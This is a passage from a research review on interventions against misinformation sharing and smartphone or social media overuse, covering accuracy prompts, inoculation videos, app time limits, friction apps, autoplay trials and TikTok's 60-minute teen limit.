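The effect also appears outside the United States. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* tested headlines about COVID-19 on more than 34,000 people, and a prompt reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4%. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment in Facebook Messenger in which accuracy nudges cut the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%, while warning flags and suggestions of related articles had no effect.

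### From a paid survey to a live feed

Survey participants are paid to look at every headline, and they usually answer within minutes of the treatment. Often half the headlines are false, a much higher share than in an ordinary feed. Participants risk nothing by saying they would share a headline, because no friend will see it. On a real feed, news appears among family photos and jokes, every post displays its likes, and users can scroll past the treatment without reading it. Surveys have a further drawback for research on overuse, because participants are paid to reach the end and so do not choose when to leave.

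The difference in how common false posts are may matter less than it seems. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* reports that a nudge still worked when false posts were rare, although the prompt was more explicit than in most experiments and came with a message about social norms.

Pennycook and his co-authors also tested their prompt on Twitter. They picked users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers consider highly untrustworthy, and followed them from harmless-looking automated accounts. They then sent the 5,379 users in the experiment a private message asking them to rate one headline. The researchers randomised the date of the message so they could compare users who had received it with those who had not yet. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of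 the news sources that users shared rose by 0.007 from a baseline of 0.34, an increase of about 2%, or 4.8% excluding days when users would have tweeted nothing anyway. On the same scale, Fox News scored 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. Quality improved only in plain retweets, not in posts to which users had added their own words, which fits the idea that prompts help people who aren't paying attention.

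*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports the largest test. A team at Meta, Facebook's owner, showed some of 33 million users an average of 3.2 accuracy prompts in place of adverts over three weeks. Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment, the proportion who did so in the hour after the first prompt fell by 2.6%, or 57 people in every 100,000. There was no detectable effect over the full three weeks. On Twitter, a separate academic team showed users about three accuracy prompt adverts a day for more than a week, and the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had shared it before.

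These effects are smaller than the 10% in surveys, but the feed only partly explains the difference. Survey participants had to read the prompt, whereas many Facebook users probably never noticed it. The prompt may have strongly affected the few who did, even though the average effect was modest.

Such trials are rare because outsiders can seldom change a live feed. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms constantly run large experiments but usually keep them secret, and collaborate with only a few chosen academics. Other researchers have to rely on surveys, imitation feeds, simulations or browser extensions. Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can build their own feeds and apps and test them on real users. That would suit the study of attention capture particularly well,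 because ranking is one of the disputed features and a closed platform controls it.

### Inoculation videos

Inoculation, one of the four boosts that Kozyreva and colleagues recommend, is meant to work on any topic. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about ninety seconds, each covering one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains how the technique works and shows a harmless example, in one case from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

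In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The videos improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, judgements of trustworthiness by 0.10 to 0.32, and sharing decisions by 0.10 to 0.22. The benefit was smaller for sharing decisions than for recognition, and for two of the five videos the effect on sharing was not statistically significant.

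The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. A comparison group of similar users, who had not seen a video, answered the same questions. Across 22,632 answers, viewers outperformed the comparison group by 0.09 on a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. If half the comparison group answered correctly, this would be an improvement of about 4.5 percentage points. Roozenbeek and his co-authors had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the result fell just short of it. They could not study what people did next, because YouTube does not publish data on behaviour such as viewing times.

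Asking viewers about manipulation also prompts them to look for it. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed the question. In four experiments with 3,832 people, they placed the video on emotional language in a simulated feed and recorded how long participants lingered on each post and which posts they liked or shared. The video made essentially no difference to these behaviours when the feed contained real tweets. When the feed contained the invented posts from the earlier study, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts, but only if every post came from the set on emotional language. The effect disappeared when posts using other techniques were added.

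Pennycook, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop the accuracy prompt, a competing approach. But the team registered its analyses in advance and used Roozenbeek's own video, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan.

Wang's experiments come closest to studying attention capture, because they measured time spent on each post. The results on time were inconclusive. The video appeared to shorten the time spent on manipulative posts in one experiment when people who switched to another browser tab during the video were excluded, but to lengthen it when people who failed attention checks were excluded. Participants also had to scroll to the end of a fixed-length feed, so they could not show self-control by leaving early, which is the decision that matters most for overuse.

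### Lateral reading and critical ignoring

Lateral reading, the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to look up its source, takes more effort than spotting a technique. Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford, who had studied professional fact-checkers, tested lessons in the skill across a city school district and published the results in 2022. Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons. About 500 pupils took part, including those in comparison classes, and those who had the lessons improved more at judging whether online sources were credible. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may have come from the teachers or the pupils.

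Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an experiment on a lighter version, in which a short list of tips, such as checking the source, improved the detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations. Hertwig's slide set *Boosting good decisions* shows another, the fact-checkers' decision tree as a pop-up. Because a pop-up appears when the reader needs it, the reader doesn't have to remember to use the skill, but then depends on whoever supplies the pop-up, as with a nudge.

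Critical ignoring uses quick checks such as lateral reading to save attention. Two minutes of lateral reading can show that a forty-minute video isn't worth starting. The skill also includes self-nudging and not replying to trolls. It is the nearest to a remedy for overuse among the skills psychologists teach for dealing with online content, because it succeeds when people leave things unread. The evidence for it comes mostly from studies of its separate parts. A direct test would have to record what people skipped and whether they spent the saved time on the next post or on something else.

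### Spotting adverts aimed at one's personality

Advertisers can use personal data to send different versions of a message to different kinds of people, a practice called microtargeting. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 828 participants tried to identify adverts that targeted them. Filling in a short questionnaire about one of their own personality traits beforehand improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, even when they received no feedback on their answers. Reading a description of the trait did not help. People seem to need to think about where they stand on a trait before they can recognise an appeal to it.

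Recognising a targeted advert is useful mainly if it makes the advert less persuasive, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) used adverts that a language model had sorted by their appeal to people high or low in openness to experience. Some participants saw adverts that matched their personality, and others saw mismatched ones. The matching adverts remained more persuasive even when people had been warned about the targeting. This doesn't refute Lorenz-Spreen and his co-authors, because a warning is a weaker measure than the questionnaire, but it means that researchers need to test separately whether people can detect targeting and whether they can resist it. Similarly, the woman with the video app may know why the next episode starts by itself and still watch it.

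### Nudges and boosts side by side

Separate experiments use different headlines and participants, so it is hard to compare a nudge in one with a boost in another. *Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy", avoided this by testing nine interventions, including accuracy nudges, literacy tips and inoculation, in the same setting with 33,233 people in the United States. A wide variety of them helped people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share. The experiment in 16 countries also compared an accuracy prompt with literacy tips, and both were broadly effective. On Facebook, an image with tips for critical thinking reduced the number of people sharing misinformation by 1.0%, and a nine-second video reminder reduced it by 3.4%, but the difference between the two could easily have arisen by chance.

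These comparisons do not settle which approach is better, partly because researchers disagree about what belongs in each group. *Countering Misinformation*, a review, counts media literacy as a boost and accuracy prompts as nudges, whereas Pennycook and Rand count literacy tips as accuracy prompts. Both views are reasonable, since a list of tips teaches people something about checking news and also reminds them that truth matters. An experiment that ends ten minutes after people read the tips cannot show whether the tips taught a skill or only served as a reminder.

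Hertwig's slides list three experiments that directly compared a nudge with a boost. The experiments concern hand hygiene in hospitals, financial decisions and flood insurance, so they offer little guidance on online content and none on time spent online.

### Distrust of true content

Teaching people to be suspicious of false content may also make them doubt true content. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw realistic posts containing a fact-check, tips for spotting fake news or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, almost all the treatments reduced belief in false claims, but they also reduced belief in true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects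 were in similar directions but not statistically significant. Alternative versions designed to avoid this problem, such as tips for spotting political bias, did no better.

Reduced belief in true claims is an important side effect because most of what people read is true. Suppose a reader meets 100 claims, of which 95 are true, and a lesson makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe each false claim and 2 points less likely to believe each true one. On average, she will believe 0.5 fewer false claims and 1.9 fewer true ones. These figures are invented, but they show why a fall in false beliefs is not enough to make an intervention a success.

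Some interventions seem to avoid this problem. In surveys, accuracy prompts did not change the sharing of true headlines, and on Facebook they had no significant effect on the number of other posts people shared. *From emergence to amplification* (2026), a review of work on health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of interventions backfiring. It also cites research suggesting that a lesson may do more harm than good for people who had not previously encountered misinformation.

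Other researchers accept that media literacy lessons can also make people doubt accurate content, and they try to limit this side effect. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate* reports that a health media literacy lesson made Americans more suspicious of accurate cancer news, and it recommends adding tips on what to trust. People with the most mistaken beliefs about cancer benefited most, which is a reason to aim such lessons at them instead of at everyone.

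*Good news or bad news?* (2025) tested a prompt that told high school students that positive stories were more likely to be false. The students became much less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. The paper defends this trade-off on the grounds that false information does greater harm. The argument is stronger for sharing than for belief, because little is lost when a teenager doesn't share a true story, but a patient who disbelieves accurate news about cancer may be seriously harmed.

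### How fast the effects fade

Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect a single prompt to have a lasting effect, because attention shifts easily. The trials on Facebook and Twitter support this view, since a few adverts over three weeks had no detectable effect, while several a day continued to work.

Brief boosts often don't have the longer-lasting effects that boosts are supposed to have. When Hoes and her co-authors surveyed their American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including those of the literacy tips. The harmful distrust of true claims had gone too. Inoculation has sometimes lasted longer. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, cites a study in which inoculation still gave full protection against misinformation about climate change after a week.

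The most thorough test of how long inoculation lasts came from Rakoen Maertens and colleagues in 2025, in five experiments with nearly 12,000 participants. They found that inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminders of the lesson partly made up for the loss. This suggests that people forget the lesson more than they lose interest in it, which is encouraging for course planners because practice improves memory. It also weakens one argument for boosts, because if a skill needs regular reminders, a platform can stop sending them just as it can withdraw a nudge.

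### Asking people to follow other accounts

Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, looked for an intervention whose effect would not fade. People rarely unfollow accounts, so following a new one is a kind of self-nudge that could improve someone's feed for years. In February 2025 the researchers bought adverts on X (formerly Twitter) aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread health misinformation. The adverts asked people to follow either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a group of scientists who explain health research to the public. Two of the four adverts made only this request, while the other two also appealed to independence by urging people to break out of their information bubble.

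X displayed the adverts 28,582 times, and users clicked on them 296 times, or about 1%. Those Nerdy Girls gained three followers, at a cost of roughly $164 each. The appeal to independence on behalf of the CDC had the highest click rate, at 1.56%.

Kurek and her co-authors are clearly right that such adverts are not worth the money, but their broader suggestion, that networks of people who follow misinformation resist change, is less certain. X counts displays rather than people, so nobody knows how many users saw an advert. The CDC would not share its list of followers, and X had ended the free access that researchers once used to get such lists. The researchers therefore could not count the CDC's new followers, but even if every click had led to one, the rate would have been only 1.3%.

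A click rate of 1% is also normal for adverts on X generally. When the researchers surveyed 400 other X users who distrusted vaccines or science, they often said they were reluctant to act on any advert or that these ones hadn't appealed to them. Many also distrusted the CDC, and few had heard of Those Nerdy Girls. Users might respond differently to a friend's recommendation or a suggestion from the app itself. But changing a feed took only two clicks, and almost nobody did it when a stranger interrupted their scrolling to ask. A request to turn off autoplay or move an app off the home screen would face the same difficulty if made in the same way.

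## Field trials on people's own phones and computers

Field trials test measures against overuse on people's own devices over days or weeks. Software usually logs each minute of use or each attempt to open an app. Participants can choose when to stop scrolling, a decision that the headline experiments left out.

### Self-set limits and a payment to cut down

In 2020 Allcott and colleagues ran the trial behind their 2026 policy brief. They published the full results in 2022, also under the title *Digital Addiction*. They recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones or social media. The adverts reached about 3.3 million people, and 26,101 clicked. After screening and a first survey, about 2,050 American adults with Android phones began the treatments, and the analysis covers 1,933 of them. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds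 which app was open, but not what the person was viewing in it. The researchers concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 of the average participant's 333 minutes of daily phone use.

A random 60% of participants received a commitment device, a feature for setting an optional daily limit on each app. The researchers asked them how long they would like to spend on each of the six apps and encouraged them to set limits to match. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. A fifth of these participants could not get more time after reaching a limit. The others could, though most of them had to wait between two and twenty minutes for it.

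Over twelve weeks, the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group. In the final week the reduction was still 19 minutes. Although participants weren't paid to keep their limits, 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. Keeping to the limits would have cut participants' earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was smaller mainly because people gave themselves extra time. People who partly understand their own present bias should behave this way, setting strict limits in advance and later allowing themselves more time.

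The researchers separately offered a random quarter of participants money to cut down. For three weeks, they could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for each hour given up. They used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

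The payment taught no skill, so its lasting effect probably reflects a weakened habit. When asked, participants correctly predicted that the payment would go on affecting them after it stopped, but they hardly acted on that knowledge. They knew three weeks in advance that the payment was coming, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn. Yet their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. A lesson explaining that apps are habit-forming may therefore teach people something they already know but don't act on.

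### How much use self-control problems cause

The trial's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use of the six apps. That is about twice the reduction the limits achieved, and the difference comes from a model of habit.

The calculation starts with the first three weeks of the limits, when use fell by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation, so that 24.3 minutes is the direct effect of temptation on use. They then estimate the strength of habit from the way the payment's effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. On their estimates, using the apps for one minute a day less in one three-week period reduces use by 0.34 minutes in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. Continued indefinitely, this adds up to about 0.49 minutes. In the long run, the total reduction R therefore consists of the direct effect plus what lighter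 use in the past contributes:

R = 24.3 + 0.49 × R, so R = 24.3 / 0.51, or about 48 minutes

Forty-eight minutes is 31% of the original 153. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues round it to about one-third.

The results of the limits fit this model poorly. If habits weakened as the estimates imply, the reduction should have grown with each period and reached about 41 minutes in the last three weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits faded, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. However, the limits are very unlikely to have removed all temptation, since most people could extend them, and most of the paper's alternative calculations produce larger estimates. The 16% is the measured effect of giving people limits and help setting them up, while the 31% is an estimate of the size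 of the underlying problem and could be too high or too low.

Allcott and his co-authors expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect if participants had not been helped to set it up. The trial took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual. Their answers gave no clear sign, however, that their self-control problems had worsened.

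### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec is a self-nudge that works by friction. It acts before someone starts using an app, whereas a time limit takes effect after they have been using it for a while. A user installs one sec and chooses the apps she wants to open less often. Whenever she tries to open one of them, it displays a message asking her to reconsider, makes her wait a few seconds and offers her a button to leave.

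*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. They also tried less often over time, making 37% fewer attempts by the end than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57%. Users said afterwards that they spent less time on the apps and were more satisfied with their use.

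This part of the research had no comparison group, so the 57% fall is less certain than the results for self-set limits. People may install such an app when their phone use has been unusually heavy, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway. The figure also measures how often people opened apps, not how long they spent on them, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time.

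To find out which parts of one sec reduce use, the researchers ran a separate online experiment in which 500 people could watch popular video clips from social media. The option to dismiss a clip had the strongest effect. The delay also reduced the number of clips people watched, but the message did not. In contrast, reminders about accuracy did change some decisions about sharing news. The message may have had no effect because people about to watch a clip have not forgotten their goals. The researchers chose the clips, and participants knew they were in a study, so the three parts might rank differently when people scroll through their own feeds late at night.

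Longer-term use looks less steady. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed data from 1,039 users over an average of about thirteen weeks. Users overwhelmingly chose to apply one sec to social media apps, and they tried to open those apps less often over time. But they also took periodic breaks from one sec, slipped into overuse, and recovered quickly when they turned it back on. The overuse during breaks suggests that the pause was holding use down, since a skill or a lasting change of habit should have survived the break.

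Both studies have authors with a stake in the result. Riedel develops the app, and one sec lists Grüning as its lead scientist. The company's research data come only from users who agree to take part and fill in surveys.

Other apps use questions instead of a delay. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes MindPhone, which asks people what they intend to do when they unlock their phones. Over 14 days, MindPhone made users more aware of their behaviour and reduced habitual use, especially among those who reported more problems at the start. MyTime, which shows the time spent on each app and prompts people to think about their goals, reduced daily use in a randomised trial with college students. So messages can sometimes help. A question that requires an answer may work better than a sentence that people can ignore, but no trial has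 directly compared MindPhone's question with one sec's message.

### Turning off autoplay

One sec and Phone Dashboard leave the apps themselves unchanged, whereas *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect of turning off one feature, autoplay. In the summer of 2023, researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 76 people in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. A random half turned it off for 10 to 17 days while the other half left it on, and a browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, as privacy laws allow, and gave them to the researchers. The records also covered the six months before the trial.

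People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group. Their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter, and the gap between videos was 24 seconds longer. They returned for another session just as soon as before.

The 21 minutes is the difference between two increases. Both groups watched more during the trial than in the previous six months, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but viewing rose less in the group without autoplay. The result for sessions is easier to interpret, because sessions became shorter without autoplay and stayed about the same with it. This matches the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which a break gives the viewer's reflective self a chance to leave. Some participants described this effect, including one who began to notice how many episodes had gone by because each had required reaching for the remote control.

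An effect of 21 minutes is surprisingly large when participants had been watching for only about 50 minutes a day, and there are reasons to expect a larger trial to find a smaller effect. Each group had only 38 people. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers compared it with the normal variation in viewing across 164 earlier periods, each as long as the trial. But neighbouring periods shared nearly all their days, so the six months of records contained only about sixteen separate periods. Netflix's records also don't show whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay keeps running for a sleeping viewer, so part of the reduction may have been in time when nobody was watching.

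When the trial ended, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. One did not want to get out of bed to look for the remote. About a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. Before the trial, 62% of all participants had expressed reluctance about videos that continue automatically, though all of them had left autoplay on. The setting was easy to overlook because Netflix offered it only in a web browser, and 92% of participants usually watched on a television. The third who planned to keep autoplay off had probably left it on before because it was the default, without ever deciding whether they wanted it.

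### Hidden feeds, greyscale and batched notifications

Removing a feed is a bigger change than stopping autoplay, because it takes away the material as well as the prompt to continue. Ulrik Lyngs and colleagues tested this on Facebook with 58 university students in a six-week trial published in 2020. During the middle weeks, one group had no news feed, another saw reminders of their goals, and a control group had only a white background. Removing the feed and showing reminders both helped students stay on task. But students often found the reminders annoying, and some without a feed worried about missing information.

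*Can't Stop* cites a related test by Lee and colleagues, in which people reported 21% less distraction when an intervention disabled features such as infinite scroll. The intervention disabled several features at once, so the test cannot show how much of the reduction was due to infinite scroll alone.

Switching a phone to greyscale makes every feature duller without removing any. Alex Holte and Richard Ferraro reported in 2020 that college students who did this for a little over a week used their phones for about 38 minutes less a day. The students almost certainly guessed the purpose of the change, so some of the reduction may reflect what they thought the researchers expected.

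Delivering notifications in batches seems to help people more than turning them off. In a two-week experiment published in 2019, Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive their notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those with ordinary notifications. Those who received none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing out. Some notifications carry news from friends, and without them people can't tell whether there is anything to check. A rule that turned off all notifications by default could do more harm than one that grouped them.

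### Obstacles that grow while people scroll

If weak friction is easy to ignore and strong friction is irritating, friction that starts gently and gradually increases might help. *Can't Stop* tested this idea for seven days on 104 Android users in the United States and Britain. An app detected scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After fifteen minutes without a break, it delivered one of three interventions at random. The first was a pop-up suggesting a break, modelled on reminders that TikTok and Instagram already use. The second gradually covered the screen with dark spots, and the third made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. Both reached full strength after three and a half minutes.

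The simple pop-up worked fastest. Half of the users who saw it stopped within 7 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 seconds for the spots. The median break before the next long session was also slightly longer after the pop-up, at 4.3 hours, compared with a little over three hours for the other two.

These times do not show that any of the three reduced scrolling overall. Every long session triggered an intervention, so there were no untreated sessions for comparison, and some people would have stopped after fifteen minutes anyway. Participants also had a financial reason to stop, because they earned 50 pence for each questionnaire, and a questionnaire appeared only when they stopped scrolling after an intervention. About 14% of the recorded sessions began within five minutes of the previous one. People may have returned to earn more, or the intervention may not have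 worked.

The comparison also put the spots at a disadvantage. Nine-tenths of the 3,000 spots appeared in the last thirty seconds, but half the users had stopped long before then. Most of them never experienced strong visual friction. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that gradual friction fails than that a clear signal works better than a faint one.

When the researchers included participants who had not experienced all three interventions, the pop-up's advantage for people with low self-control remained, but the similar result for impulsive people weakened. For late-night use, sleepy people may have responded to the spots about as quickly as to the pop-up, but the evidence narrowly missed the researchers' chosen threshold.

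### When friction drives people away

The same participants rated each intervention after they stopped scrolling, for usefulness, satisfaction, control, irritation and fit with their goals. People who kept scrolling for more than about a minute after the pop-up or the start of the vibrations gave noticeably lower ratings. For the spots, ratings did not fall until 2 minutes and 43 seconds, though their average rating was the lowest of the three. People who never stopped scrolling during a session gave no rating at that point, so the scores may leave out some of the most annoyed users.

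Users react more strongly to stronger measures. *Can't Stop* cites research in which users dismissed timers, disabled reminders and abandoned apps that locked them out, because they felt controlled. It also describes an experiment in which people had to interact with each post before scrolling to the next. They paid more attention to the posts but found the repetition frustrating. In a study of distraction blockers at work, the blockers helped people with low self-control concentrate but stressed people with high self-control. The theoretical example of the midnight pause involved the same trade-off.

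*InteractOut* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that tools against overuse often fail because they are either too restrictive or too flexible. It proposes leaving the screen's content unchanged and making taps and swipes slightly harder. People who set their own time limits face the same dilemma, because a four-hour limit may never take effect and a ten-minute limit may lead them to delete the tool within a week. Phone Dashboard addressed this by letting people extend their limits or abandon them for good. Only about 4% abandoned them, which suggests that letting people loosen their limits can keep them from quitting the tool, though it reduces their use by less.

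### Teaching people to rearrange their phones

In most of these trials, researchers or an app made the change instead of teaching people to make it themselves. Kozyreva and colleagues, who recommend self-nudging, note that learning to adjust one's own default settings can take time and effort at first, and possibly guidance.

Jay Olson and colleagues tested such guidance in research published in 2022. They gave people a list of ten strategies, including turning off non-essential notifications and switching the screen to greyscale, and let them choose which to follow. In the randomised part, 70 people either received the list or only monitored their screen time. Those with the list reported less problematic use and better sleep, and they spent less time on their phones. Their scores for problematic use stayed at normal levels for at least six weeks.

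This trial is the closest thing to a test of a boost against attention capture. Its results are encouraging, but they leave open the central question of whether the benefit came from a skill people learned or from the changed settings on their phones. Once someone has turned off her notifications, they stay off whether or not she remembers why. Only a test on a new phone, or with the original settings restored, could separate the two effects. Because people chose from ten strategies, it is also impossible to tell which ones worked.

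*Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a 2025 experiment, used only features built into the iPhone, which were easy to turn on but also easy for participants to switch off. Old patterns of use began to return after a few days. The paper attributes this to a lack of control over participants' behaviour, but nudges, by definition, leave people free to opt out.

Wellspent, an app tested in a randomised trial, lets users choose the social media apps that cause them trouble and set time limits, then shows a full-screen message encouraging them to stop when they reach a limit. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that users spent less time on their most problematic apps and had fewer problems with their smartphones overall. They did not report significantly fewer problems with social media apps, and their self-efficacy, or confidence that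 they could control their use, did not improve significantly either. A boost should make people more capable, and people usually notice when they become more capable, so Wellspent seems to have worked more as a well-timed reminder than as training.

### Volunteers and dropouts

A trial can only include people who agree to take part. Those who install one sec have already decided to open certain apps less often, so their results are weak evidence about people who have not. Allcott and his co-authors reduced this problem by using adverts that hid the subject of their study. As a result, their sample was mixed, and 42% of participants said they already used their phones the right amount. The limits and the payment improved answers about addiction and wellbeing two to three times as much among participants with above-average interest in restricting their use as among the rest. A trial that recruited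 only people who wanted to cut down would therefore make a tool look more beneficial than it would be for people in general.

The sample was still younger, better educated and more female than the American public. When the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose, so these differences probably did not exaggerate the result. The researchers could not correct for characteristics they had not measured, such as willingness to let researchers record one's phone use.

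People who dislike a treatment may also drop out before their outcomes are measured. In the limits trial, only 5.6% dropped out after learning which treatment they would receive. The researchers ran two surveys before the treatments so that less committed people would leave early, and paid most of the money at the end. They also told participants how much dropping out would harm the study and gave them a last chance to leave. In the scrolling experiment, 792 people registered but 524 never installed the app. After exclusions for failed attention checks, 214 remained for the full week, and the main analysis used the 104 who had experienced all three interventions. Many of the others had rarely scrolled for fifteen minutes at a time or had lost interest. The results therefore describe people who scroll for long periods and tolerate a researcher's app while they do.

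### Where the saved time goes

In the limits trial, participants offset part of the time they saved on the six main apps by using other apps and devices. Use of other apps on the same phone rose by 12 minutes a day, about half the time saved. Participants also reported about 4 more minutes a day on the same six services on other devices, such as laptops, although this estimate relies on memory and is only marginally significant. If both figures are right, the 22 minutes saved on the six apps shrink to a net reduction of about 6. The shift is harmless if people moved to podcasts or maps, but less so if they moved to games.

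People who received the payment, by contrast, did not noticeably increase their use of other apps, and they reported spending 8 minutes a day less on the six services on other devices. Allcott and his co-authors do not explain the difference. Perhaps a limit interrupts someone who still wants to look at her phone, while a payment gives her a reason to put it away. If so, switching off a feature in one app may resemble the limit more than the payment. The Netflix trial could not detect whether people who stopped after one episode went on to watch YouTube.

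### Whether people are better off

Even when people do save time, it may not make them much happier. In the limits trial, participants answered questions about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, concentration, distraction and sleep. The payment improved a combined score by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits improved it by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the payment's effect is also weak after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither the payment nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. An earlier experiment, in which some of the same researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, saved a similar amount of time and also improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

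The results for Wellspent are no stronger. Changes in wellbeing over time did not differ significantly between the two groups, although people with the app reported higher wellbeing and less stress at the final survey. The benefit for stress was greater among those who began with more problematic use. The Netflix trial did not measure wellbeing.

Small effects on happiness make sense if the last half-hour on a phone is neither very enjoyable nor very harmful. Participants in the limits trial gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they cannot have valued that time highly. Allcott and his co-authors estimate from their model that overuse costs the average person about 22 cents a day. They caution that they could not measure how the effects would build up over a longer period, when people might gain peace of mind or come to miss their friends online. Their trial also changed some people's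 phones but not their friends' phones, so it could not show what would happen if a whole class or workplace cut down together.

The clearest gains were in outcomes participants had wanted from the start. With either the limits or the payment, they were less likely to use their phones for longer than they intended, lose sleep because of them or pick them up mindlessly. The gap between their actual and ideal use also narrowed, by about 5 percentage points with the limits and 9 with the payment.

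## Tools that platforms have already introduced

Social media companies have introduced time limits, break reminders and other prompts, often while politicians or journalists were criticising the companies. They can switch on a new tool for millions of people at once, including those who would never volunteer for a trial, and can measure the result more precisely than any outside researcher. But they have published very little about whether these tools reduced the time people spent on their services. The best-documented case is TikTok's daily limit for teenagers, and the documents became public mainly through lawsuits.

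### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for every account held by a user under 18. Fortune (2023) reported that teenagers who reached the limit would have to enter a passcode, making an "active decision" to keep watching. For children under 13, a parent would have to set or enter the passcode, which would allow another 30 minutes.

After teenagers have spent an hour on TikTok in a day, the app shows a screen that requires a passcode to continue. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, one of more than a dozen state attorneys general suing TikTok, the screen displays the passcode, 1234, under the question "Ready to close TikTok?". The only button is large and red and reads "Return to TikTok". The screen appears once a day, so a teenager who enters the passcode at five in the afternoon can continue until midnight without seeing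 it again. Users can also set the limit anywhere between 40 minutes and two hours, or turn it off.

TikTok's "limit" is on by default, but it is only a reminder that adds a few seconds of friction. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, TikTok decided against making users create their own passcode because remembering it would create too much friction.

TikTok tested the prompt in March 2023, and teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports these figures from Kentucky's complaint, which the Associated Press saw in full before a judge sealed it. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years. Here are the documents the app tried* (2024) gives the same numbers. The Massachusetts complaint and the Hawai‘i Attorney General's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) describe the test and its tiny effect,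 but their public versions black out the minutes.

OPB describes 108.5 minutes as teenagers' use before they had the tool, which suggests a before-and-after comparison, but the Massachusetts Attorney General calls the study an A/B test. If so, it had a random comparison group, and the difference of a minute and a half is a fair estimate of the prompt's effect, at least in the short run. The published accounts don't give the number of teenagers, the length of the test or the margin of error.

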